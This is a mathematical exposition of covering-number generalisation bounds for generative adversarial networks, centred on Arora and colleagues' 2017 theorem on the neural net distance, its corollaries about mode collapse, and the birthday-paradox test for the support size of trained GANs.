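# Generalisation bounds for generative adversarial networks from covering numbers

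## GANs, distances between distributions, and covering numbers

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns from examples, such as photographs, to produce new samples resembling them. The generator turns random noise into samples. The discriminator scores each sample and is trained to give real examples high scores and generated ones low scores, while the generator is trained to raise the scores of its output. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. Diffusion models and flow matching came later and learn to generate samples without a discriminator.

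A GAN's generator should reproduce an unknown distribution (all photographs of faces, say), but training only compares its output with a finite sample from that distribution. A generator that returned only copies of the training photographs would match the sample perfectly and miss almost everything else. Generalisation bounds are theorems that limit how much the generated distribution's distance to the sample can differ from its distance to the true distribution. Many known bounds for GANs use covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to approximate every function that a class of networks can compute.

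### The GAN objective as a distance

Write $\mu$ for the true distribution, $g$ for a generator, $z$ for its random input and $\nu_g$ for the distribution of its output $g(z)$. In the original GAN the discriminator $D$ returns a number between 0 and 1, and training is a game over a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(g(z)))].$$

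Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean and $\log$ the natural logarithm. Suppose for a moment that $D$ can be any function at all. At a point where $\mu$ has density $a$ and $\nu_g$ has density $b$, the best output is the $t$ that maximises $a\log t + b\log(1-t)$, which is $t=a/(a+b)$. Substituting this discriminator turns the inner maximum into $2\,\mathrm{JS}(\mu,\nu_g) - 2\log 2$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

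$$\mathrm{JS}(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mu\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\mu+\nu}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\nu\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\mu+\nu}{2}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\rho)$ is the mean under $\mu$ of the logarithm of the ratio of $\mu$'s density to $\rho$'s. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, $\log 2\approx 0.69$, for distributions that do not overlap.

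No one can compute that ideal discriminator, because it requires the density of the true distribution. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, therefore analyse the maximum over the discriminators that a given network architecture can actually represent. They also allow other functions in place of the logarithm. With the identity function the objective becomes, up to a constant, a plain difference of two means, which is the form that the Wasserstein GAN of 2017 uses. For a class $\mathcal F$ of discriminators, the inner maximum is then

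$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[f]\big),$$

where sup is the least upper bound (the maximum, whenever some discriminator attains it). If $\mathcal F$ is a class of neural networks, this is the neural net distance. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, meaning every function whose output changes by no more than the distance between its inputs, it is the Wasserstein distance $W(\mu,\nu)$. Proofs usually assume that $\mathcal F$ contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, so that the sign of the difference does not matter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, read a whole family of GAN variants in this way, each with its own choice of $\mathcal F$.

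The choice of distance matters, as two examples on the real line show. In the first, $\mu$ is concentrated at 0 and $\nu$ at a point $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta>0$, so it does not decrease as the two distributions get closer. The Wasserstein distance is $\theta$, and so is the distance defined by the discriminator class of functions $x\mapsto ax$ with $|a|\le 1$. In the second example, $\mu$ has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and $\nu$ is concentrated at ½. Both distributions have mean ½, so every function $ax$ has the same average under both. The distance defined by this discriminator class is therefore 0, although the Wasserstein distance is ½.

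The inequality behind the example extends to real discriminators, which are far richer than $x\mapsto ax$. If every discriminator in $\mathcal F$ has Lipschitz constant at most $K$, then $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)\le K\,W(\mu,\nu)$. No comparably simple bound holds in the other direction. A theorem that makes the neural net distance small therefore limits how well the chosen discriminators can distinguish the two distributions, but bounding the Wasserstein distance takes further work.

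### Three sources of error

Let $\hat\mu_n$ be the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training samples. Training minimises $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\nu)$ over the distributions $\nu$ that the generator class $\mathcal G$ can produce. It rarely finds the exact minimum, so suppose that the trained distribution $\hat\nu$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\hat\nu)\le \inf_{\nu\in\mathcal G} d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\nu)+\varepsilon .$$

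The neural net distance obeys the triangle inequality, because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. For any other distribution $\nu$ in the generator class,

$$\begin{aligned} d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\nu) &\le d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\hat\nu)\\ &\le d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\nu)+\varepsilon\\ &\le 2\,d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)+\varepsilon . \end{aligned}$$

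Choosing the best $\nu$ in the class gives the inequality from which Zhang and colleagues start:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\nu)-\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)\;\le\; 2\,d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the excess distance, the amount by which the trained generator falls short of the best one its architecture allows. The total error has an approximation part (the distance from $\mu$ to the best generator in the class), a sampling part (twice the distance between the true distribution and its sample) and an optimisation part $\varepsilon$. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organises the theory of trained networks in general around the same split.

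Covering numbers help bound only the sampling error. The optimisation error $\varepsilon$ is assumed. GAN training alternates gradient steps on two networks, and the inequality does not show that those steps end near the minimum. If $\varepsilon$ is large, the bound is large even when the sampling error is small.

It may look odd that the size of the generator class has dropped out of the sampling term. That happens because the derivation puts the generator's exact distribution into the objective. In practice the training program estimates it from $m$ random inputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$, and then, as Jiao and colleagues set out, the right side gains

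$$2\sup_{f\in\mathcal F,\,g\in\mathcal G}\left|\mathbb{E}_z[f(g(z))]-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m f(g(z_j))\right| .$$

The factor 2 appears because the proof replaces the estimate with the exact distribution twice, once for the trained generator and once for the generator it is compared with. This supremum is over the composite class of all functions obtained by applying a discriminator to a generator's output, so here the generator's size matters. Generating random noise takes only computing time, so one can argue that $m$ can be made large enough to ignore the term. Judging the generator by a class of test functions other than the discriminators used in training adds another term, equal to twice the largest gap between a test function and its nearest discriminator.

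Arora and colleagues define generalisation a little differently, as closeness of $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\hat\nu_m)$ to $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)$, where $\hat\nu_m$ is a sample of size $m$ from the generated distribution $\nu$. By the triangle inequality, the gap between the two is at most $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(\nu,\hat\nu_m)$. Under either definition, we therefore need to know how far a distribution can be from a sample of itself, as measured by a class of discriminators.

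### From one function to a whole class

For a single function the answer is classical. Fix $f$ before drawing the sample, and suppose that its values lie in an interval of length $c$. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr\left(\left|\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\right|>t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2/c^2}.$$

The distance $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ is determined by the worst $f$ for the sample, and that $f$ changes with the sample. If the class $\mathcal F$ is unrestricted, the distance need not approach 0 as $n$ grows. For example, if $\mu$ has a density, the function equal to 1 at the $n$ training points and 0 everywhere else has sample mean 1 and true mean 0 for every $n$.

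A finite class causes no such difficulty. The probability that at least one of $N$ functions deviates by more than $t$ is at most the sum of the $N$ separate probabilities (the union bound), hence at most $2Ne^{-2nt^2/c^2}$. Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $N$ functions at once, a deviation of at most

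$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

In their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) prove this for prediction errors and then extend it to infinite classes. The extension is possible because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound stays useful even for a very large finite class.

Network classes are infinite, since weights vary continuously, but many of their functions are nearly the same. The covering number $N(r)$ is the smallest number of functions, taken from the class, such that every function in the class lies within $r$ of one of them. The distance between two functions is here the largest difference between their outputs on any input. (Some definitions let the covering functions lie outside the class. Doubling the radius brings them back in.)

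Take a cover of radius $r$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound control its $N(r)$ members simultaneously. Any other discriminator $f$ has a nearest member $f'$ in the cover, and replacing $f$ by $f'$ changes its true mean by at most $r$ and its sample mean by at most $r$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(r)+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+2r .$$

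The radius of the cover can be chosen freely. Kakade's lecture notes *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* give a bound of the same form and minimise it over the radius. A smaller radius shrinks the second term but makes the cover larger.

The class $x\mapsto ax$, with $|a|\le1$ and inputs between 0 and 1, gives a numerical example of the trade-off. Two functions with coefficients $a$ and $a'$ differ by at most $|a-a'|$, so covering the class to within $r$ reduces to covering the interval from −1 to 1 to within $r$. For this, $\lceil 1/r\rceil$ points (rounding up) are enough, placed at $-1+r,\,-1+3r$ and so on. Each function's values span an interval of length at most 1, so $c=1$. For $n=1000$ and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the bound has the following values.

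| Radius $r$ | Functions in the cover | Hoeffding and union bound | Moving to the cover, $2r$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.055 | 0.2 | 0.255 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.02 | 0.084 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.074 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.080 | 0.0002 | 0.081 |

Using ten times as many functions adds less than 0.01 to the first term and reduces the second from 0.2 to 0.02. The best radius is near 0.002, and the bound slowly gets worse at smaller radii.

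This class doesn't need a cover, because the largest deviation over all $|a|\le1$ is the absolute difference between the true mean and the sample mean of $x$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this difference by 0.043. The covering argument gives a bound about 1.7 times as large. It doesn't use the fact that the deviations of the functions in the cover are all multiples of the same number.

With more parameters the cover grows much faster. Suppose a class has $p$ parameters, each between −1 and 1, and that moving every parameter by at most $s$ changes the function's output by at most $\Lambda s$. A grid of parameter settings then yields a cover of the functions, and

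$$N(r)\le\lceil \Lambda/r\rceil^{\,p},\qquad \log N(r)\le p\,\log\lceil\Lambda/r\rceil .$$

The Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ appears inside a logarithm, but the number of parameters $p$ multiplies the whole expression. With $p=1000$, $n=1000$, $\Lambda=1$ and outputs in an interval of length 1, the first term alone is 1.07 at $r=0.1$, and no choice of radius brings the total below about 1.27. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, even though 1000 parameters is tiny for a discriminator. The first generalisation bound for GANs, by Arora and colleagues, counts parameters in essentially this way. Later work such as *On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control* (2018) covers each layer's weight matrix separately and multiplies the counts.

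### Rademacher complexity

A second route to $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ puts off the counting and first replaces the unknown true means by something one can compute from the sample. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability ½. The Rademacher complexity of the class is

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i),$$

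with the mean taken over both the signs and the sample. It measures how well the best function in the class can line up with pure noise. For a class with one function it is 0. For the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1, on distinct sample points, it is 1, because some function reproduces any pattern of signs exactly.

The step from means to signs is called symmetrisation, and its proof is short. Imagine a second sample $x_1',\dots,x_n'$ from the same distribution. The true mean of $f$ equals the expected mean on this second sample, and moving the expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result:

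$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\le\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i')-f(x_i)\big).$$

Since $x_i$ and $x_i'$ have the same distribution, exchanging them changes nothing on average. Exchanging them flips the sign of the $i$-th difference, so one may multiply each difference by $\sigma_i$ for free. Splitting the supremum into one part for each sample then gives

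$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\le 2R_n(\mathcal F).$$

This bounds the average over samples. To get a statement about the sample one actually has, suppose that all discriminator outputs lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Changing one training example then moves $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ by at most $2\Delta/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality (a relative of Hoeffding's for functions that depend only a little on each input) keeps the distance within $\Delta\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$ of its average, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Together with the error split above,

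$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\nu)-\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)\le 4R_n(\mathcal F)+2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon .$$

Zhang and colleagues prove this bound with a 2 in front of the Rademacher complexity because their definition of the complexity already contains a factor of 2.

We can calculate the complexity of the toy class by hand. The best $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so $R_n$ is the mean absolute value of $\frac1n\sum\sigma_i x_i$, which is at most $1/\sqrt n$. With $n=1000$, this bounds the expected gap by 0.063. Deep networks rarely allow such a direct calculation, so we use covering numbers to bound their complexity.

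The basic tool is Massart's lemma, the counterpart of the union bound. For a finite class of $N$ functions with outputs between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, it gives $R_n\le\Delta\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. Applying it to a cover of radius $r$ gives $R_n(\mathcal F)\le r+\Delta\sqrt{2\log N(r)/n}$, which is the single-cover bound with slightly different constants. The advantage is that the cover only has to match functions at the $n$ sample points, because the signs multiply only the values of $f$ at those points. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses this for GANs and bounds the size of such covers using the pseudo-dimension, which measures how many points a class can fit in every possible pattern of high and low values.

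### Dudley's entropy integral

A single cover gives a looser bound than necessary. Making the leftover error small requires a fine cover with very many members, and Massart's lemma then multiplies $\Delta$, the full size of the functions, by the square root of the logarithm of the number of members. But most members of a fine cover differ from their nearest neighbours by much less than $\Delta$.

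Chaining exploits this by using many covers at once. Assume that the class contains the zero function, and take covers of radius $r_j=2^{-j}\Delta$ for $j=0,1,2,\dots$ The coarsest needs only the zero function. Approximate $f$ by its nearest member $f_j$ in each cover and write

$$f=(f_1-f_0)+(f_2-f_1)+\dots+(f_J-f_{J-1})+(f-f_J).$$

The functions $f_j$ and $f_{j-1}$ both lie close to $f$, so their difference has size at most $r_j+r_{j-1}=3r_j$. There are at most $N(r_j)N(r_{j-1})\le N(r_j)^2$ such differences. Massart's lemma bounds the contribution of level $j$ by

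$$3r_j\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(r_j)^2}{n}}=6\,r_j\sqrt{\frac{\log N(r_j)}{n}} .$$

The number of functions at a fine level is still huge, but now it comes multiplied by the small radius $r_j$. Since $r_j$ is twice the spacing $r_j-r_{j+1}$, adding up the levels gives at most 12 times the area under a curve. Stopping the chain near a radius $\alpha$ leaves a remainder of at most $4\alpha$, and the result is Dudley's entropy integral:

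$$R_n(\mathcal F)\le\inf_{0<\alpha<\Delta}\left(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{\Delta}\sqrt{\log N(r)}\,dr\right).$$

Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* gives a version with the same constants, 4 and 12, where the distance between functions is an average over the sample points instead of the largest difference.

The integral's improvement over a single cover depends on how quickly the covering number grows, and is clearest for very large classes. For bounded functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 on a cube of dimension $k$, $\log N(r)$ grows like $r^{-k}$. A single cover balances $\sqrt{r^{-k}/n}$ against $r$, which gives an error of order $n^{-1/(k+2)}$. In Dudley's bound, the integral term grows like $\alpha^{1-k/2}/\sqrt{n}$ for $k>2$, and balancing it against $\alpha$ gives $n^{-1/k}$, the rate that Jiao and colleagues report for this class. In dimension 10,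 halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data according to the single-cover bound and about 1,000 times as much according to the integral. Both requirements are large, and both concern what is essentially the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and its sample.

For a class with $p$ parameters, $\log N(r)$ grows only like $p\log(1/r)$ as $r$ shrinks, so the integral is finite even when it starts at radius 0. The bound is then of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, while a single cover gives $\sqrt{p\log n/n}$. The constant 12 can easily cancel this saving of a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the toy class with $n=1000$, the integral is about 1.07, which gives a bound of 0.41 on the Rademacher complexity and 0.82 on the expected gap. The latter is about eleven times the 0.074 that the best single cover gives with 95% confidence. For this class, the integral would give a smaller bound than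 that cover only at sample sizes far beyond any data set.

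## Arora and colleagues (2017): a bound that counts discriminator parameters

Arora and colleagues first show that even an enormous sample can be very far from the distribution it came from in Jensen–Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance. They then prove that, in neural net distance, a sample is close to its distribution once its size is roughly proportional to the number of discriminator parameters. An awkward corollary is that a generator that can produce only a limited number of images can fool every discriminator in the class.

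### Two distances that do not generalise

Lemma 1 of the paper concerns a very simple distribution. Let $\mu$ be the Gaussian in $k$ dimensions with mean 0 and variance $1/k$ in each coordinate, so that a typical draw has length close to 1. Let $\hat\mu_n$ be a sample of $n$ points, where $n$ may grow like any fixed power of $k$. For large $k$,

$$\mathrm{JS}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)=\log 2,\qquad W(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\ge 1.1 .$$

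The first part holds because a distribution with a density gives probability 0 to any finite set of points. So $\mu$ and its sample do not overlap, and the divergence takes its maximum value for every $n$.

For the second part, the difference of two independent draws is Gaussian with variance $2/k$ in each coordinate, so its length is usually close to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The probability that two draws lie within 1.2 of each other falls exponentially with $k$. Let $f(y)$ be the distance from $y$ to the nearest sample point. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and is 0 at every sample point, so $W(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ is at least the mean of $f$ under $\mu$. A fresh draw is at least 1.2 away from all $n$ points, except with probability at most $ne^{-ck}$ for some constant $c>0$. The mean of $f$ is therefore at least $1.2\,(1-ne^{-ck})$, which exceeds 1.1 when $k$ is large.

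A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has $k=3072$ coordinates. In that dimension, a standard tail bound shows that two draws from $\mu$ are within 1.2 of each other with probability below $10^{-32}$, and the Wasserstein distance from a sample of $10^{30}$ points to $\mu$ would still be more than 1.1 on average. A single point at the origin is closer to $\mu$ than this, because its Wasserstein distance to $\mu$ is the mean length of a draw, which is at most 1.

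If a GAN has learned perfectly, so that $\nu=\mu$, the true distance is 0. But a sample of real points and a sample of generated points are still at least 1.1 apart in Wasserstein distance and $\log2$ apart in Jensen–Shannon divergence. Anyone relying on the measured distance would conclude that training had failed.

Suppose instead that the generator has memorised its data and returns a random training point each time. With enough generated samples, the measured distance to the training set is close to 0, but the true distance is still at least 1.1, or $\log 2$ for the other measure. So minimising either measured distance would favour this generator over the perfect one.

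Blurring both samples with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2/k$ per coordinate gives each a density but doesn't help much. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the blurred samples stays above $\log2-1/n$ as long as $\sigma$ is below a small constant divided by $\sqrt{\log n}$.

None of this contradicts the practical success of the Wasserstein GAN, which despite its name minimises a neural net distance.

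### The theorem and its proof

Let the discriminators be networks $D_v$ with outputs between 0 and 1, where the parameter vector $v$ has $p$ entries and length at most 1. (Rescaling brings any bounded set of parameters into this form.) Changing the parameters from $v$ to $v'$ changes the output on any input by at most $\Lambda\|v-v'\|$. A concave function $\phi$ takes the place of the logarithm in the GAN objective. Its values lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and its Lipschitz constant is $\ell$. The distance is then

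$$d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{v}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\phi(D_v(x))]+\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\phi(1-D_v(x))]\Big)-2\phi(\tfrac12),$$

and $\phi(t)=t$ gives back the neural net distance. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap one is prepared to accept and no longer the optimisation error. Theorem 3.1 states that, for some universal constant $c$, samples $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ of at least

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(\Lambda\ell p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

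points each are enough: with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$, the distance between the two samples then differs from the distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ by no more than $\varepsilon$.

The proof reduces the claim to one about individual discriminators. Suppose that for every $v$ the sample mean of $\phi(D_v(x))$ on the real data is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true mean, and that the same holds for $\phi(1-D_v(x))$ on the generated data. Then, for each discriminator, the sum of the two means changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when samples replace the distributions, so the largest sum over all discriminators also changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

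The next step replaces the infinitely many parameter vectors by a finite net. Choose vectors in the unit ball one after another, each more than $s$ away from all the earlier ones, until there is no room for another. Every vector in the ball is now within $s$ of a chosen one. The balls of radius $s/2$ around the chosen vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+s/2$. Volume in $p$ dimensions grows as the $p$-th power of the radius, so the number of chosen vectors is at most

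$$\left(\frac{1+s/2}{s/2}\right)^{p}=\left(1+\frac2s\right)^{p}\le\left(\frac3s\right)^{p}\qquad(s\le1).$$

Arora and colleagues take $s=\varepsilon/(8\Lambda\ell)$. The logarithm of the size of the net is then at most $p\log(24\Lambda\ell/\varepsilon)$. (Their version has an additional $p$ inside the logarithm, which makes little difference.)

For a single $v$ in the net, $\phi(D_v(x))$ lies in an interval of length $2\Delta$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

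$$\Pr\left(\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(D_v(x))]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(D_v(x_i))\Big|>\frac\varepsilon4\right)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{32\Delta^2}\right).$$

The union bound over the net and over the two samples multiplies the right side by twice the size of the net. The total failure probability is at most $e^{-p}$ if

$$n\ge\frac{32\Delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(p\log\frac{24\Lambda\ell}{\varepsilon}+p+\log4\right).$$

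Every parameter vector $v$ outside the net is within distance $s$ of a vector in the net, and replacing $v$ with that vector changes $\phi(D_v(x))$ by at most $\ell\Lambda s=\varepsilon/8$ on every input $x$. As in the general covering argument, the true mean and the sample mean therefore each change by at most $\varepsilon/8$. Since the two means differ by at most $\varepsilon/4$ on the net, they differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ at $v$, as required.

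With $\phi(t)=t$ the values lie in an interval of length 1, so 8 replaces $32\Delta^2$, and the formula can be evaluated for small discriminators.

| Parameters $p$ | Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ | Accepted gap $\varepsilon$ | Sufficient sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.2 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10.7 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 23 million |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 52 million |

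Multiplying $\Lambda$ by a thousand only about doubles the requirement, whereas multiplying $p$ by ten increases it tenfold. In deep networks, $\Lambda$ can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the logarithm reduces this to a factor proportional to depth.

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the gap for a given sample. Up to a constant it is

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{p\,\log(\Lambda\ell n)}{n}} .$$

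The data dimension $k$ enters only through the size of the discriminator and its Lipschitz constant. For the Gaussian of Lemma 1, a number of samples proportional to $p$, up to a logarithmic factor, is therefore enough, whereas the Wasserstein distance would need exponentially many in $k$. But the formula is uninformative until $n$ is well above $p$, and image discriminators usually have far more parameters than there are training images.

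### Every generator met in training

Theorem 3.1 compares two fixed distributions, but a GAN's generator changes at every step and depends on the training images. This dependence would normally invalidate a proof that treats the images as a fresh sample. Corollary 3.1 shows that the same sample size is enough for all the generators $g_1,\dots,g_K$ produced during training, provided that $\log K\le p$.

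The reason is that the proof places separate conditions on the real and generated data. The condition on the real data involves only the discriminators, so once it holds, it holds for every generator, including one trained on those same images. The condition on the generated data does involve the generator, but the corollary assumes fresh noise for each one, so each $g_t$ is fixed before its samples are drawn. A union bound over the $K$ generators adds $\log K$ to an exponent that already contains a multiple of $p$. With 1,000 parameters, $K$ could be as large as $e^{1000}$, so the number of training steps is never a practical restriction. The proof does need the fresh noise, though. If training reused one fixed set of noise inputs throughout, the proof would have to control the composite class of discriminators and generators together.

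### Why the plain logarithm fails

The proof uses both assumptions on $\phi$, but the logarithm in the original GAN satisfies neither. It is unbounded, since $\log t$ goes to $-\infty$ as $t$ goes to 0. For example, if a discriminator returns $e^{-10n}$ on a region of probability $1/n$ and 1 everywhere else, the true mean of $\log D(x)$ is $-10$. But a sample of $n$ points misses the region about 37% of the time, and then the sample mean is 0.

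The logarithm also becomes arbitrarily steep near 0. Halving a discriminator's output from 0.001 to 0.0005 changes the output by only 0.0005 but changes its logarithm by 0.69, so a fine net of discriminators need not be a fine net of their losses.

The usual fix is $\phi(t)=\log(\tau+(1-\tau)t)$ for a small constant $\tau$, which Arora and colleagues note is common in practice. Its values lie between $\log\tau$ and 0, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\tau$. For $\tau=0.001$, the interval has length 6.9, which multiplies the required sample size by 6.9², or about 48, compared with $\phi(t)=t$. The larger Lipschitz constant adds another $6.9\,p$ inside the brackets.

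### A small stock of images can pass as the whole distribution

The theorem treats all distributions alike, including one made of finitely many points. Corollary 3.2 takes $\nu$ to be a sample from $\mu$ itself. The condition on the real data then bounds the score of every discriminator: replacing $\hat\mu_n$ by $\mu$ changes it by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and if both distributions are $\mu$, concavity gives $\phi(t)+\phi(1-t)\le2\phi(\tfrac12)$, so no discriminator gains anything. Hence, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$,

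$$d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{as soon as}\quad n\ge\frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(\Lambda\ell p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

So a generator that picks at random from about $p/\varepsilon^2$ fixed images (ignoring the logarithm) is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution for every discriminator with $p$ parameters. By Lemma 1, the same generator can be 1.1 away in Wasserstein distance. Fresh draws from $\mu$ work as well as training images, so a test for copied training images would not detect this failure. It is a form of mode collapse, in which a generator leaves out much of the variety in its data.

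Training the discriminator on more images doesn't solve the problem either, because its $p$ parameters limit it. A larger discriminator raises the number of images that a generator needs in the proof to fool it, but raises the sample size for generalisation by the same factor.

A related argument in the same paper suggests why generators tend to win the game. Suppose that, for any chosen point, some generator can produce outputs arbitrarily close to it. Then a mixture of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ such generators, up to logarithmic factors, leaves every discriminator within $\varepsilon$ of random guessing, whatever the true distribution. Winning the game is therefore only weak evidence that a generator has learned the distribution.

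*Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2017) proves that BiGAN and ALI have the same weakness. These two closely related designs train an encoder that turns each real image into a code. The discriminator compares a real image paired with its code against a generated image paired with the noise it came from. The proof assumes that real images contain a little noise, for instance Gaussian noise in every hundredth pixel. The encoder copies out those pixels. The generator stores a limited set of images, uses its random input to select one, and writes that input into the same pixels. Both kinds of pair then consist of a noisy image and its noise. About $p/\varepsilon^2$ stored images, times a squared logarithm, are enough to keep every discriminator's advantage below $\varepsilon$, even though the codes carry no information about what the images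 show.

All of these constructions prove that bad solutions exist. They don't show that gradient training finds them.

### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for the problem in trained networks, using a test based on the birthday paradox. If a distribution consists of $N$ equally likely images, then $s$ draws contain about $s^2/2$ pairs, each of which matches with probability $1/N$. The chance of at least one match is about $1-e^{-s^2/(2N)}$, which passes one half near $s=1.18\sqrt N$. For $N=365$, this means that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday.

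A GAN's output is continuous, so exact repeats practically never occur, and the test looks for near-duplicates. The experimenter draws $s$ images, uses a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any pair shows essentially the same picture. This is repeated many times. When half the batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate, $s^2$ is a rough estimate of the number of distinct images (the support size). Because a person confirms every duplicate, the program's mistakes can only make the estimate too high.

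Arora and Zhang trained GANs on two image collections. On CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they compared DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with a mixture of three DCGANs and with ALI. They measured similarity between these images by pixel distance. On CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small pictures in each of ten classes, they used Stacked GAN, then the best generator for that collection, and measured similarity with the features of a trained classifier.

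| Generator and subject | Batch size with duplicates about half the time | Estimated support $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN and mixture of DCGANs, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, automobiles and frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, cats and trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships | 500 | 250,000 |

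The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training images, so these GANs were repeating their own outputs and not copying the training set. The estimate for DCGAN changed in the 2018 version of the study, Arora, Risteski and Zhang's *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, which also includes the theorem on encoders. According to Manisha and Gujar's survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), that version estimates 640,000 distinct faces for DCGAN and 1 million for ALI. The earlier estimate for DCGAN was lower than the number of training photographs, and the revised one is about three times that number.

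Such numbers can be considered small or large depending on the comparison, and the data are compatible with both readings. Arora and Zhang compare them with the practically unlimited variety of possible face pictures and conclude that the GANs had not learned the distribution. Webster (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, calls the estimate crude and takes it as a sign that the support could be large relative to the training set.

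In the experiment closest to Corollary 3.2, Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with eight discriminator sizes and kept the other settings fixed. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This loosely fits the theory's $p/\varepsilon^2$. The corollary gives a number of images that is enough to fool the discriminator, but it doesn't predict that training will stop at that number. A larger discriminator also changes the generator's training signal, which could itself raise diversity. Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude and ask for more extensive ones.

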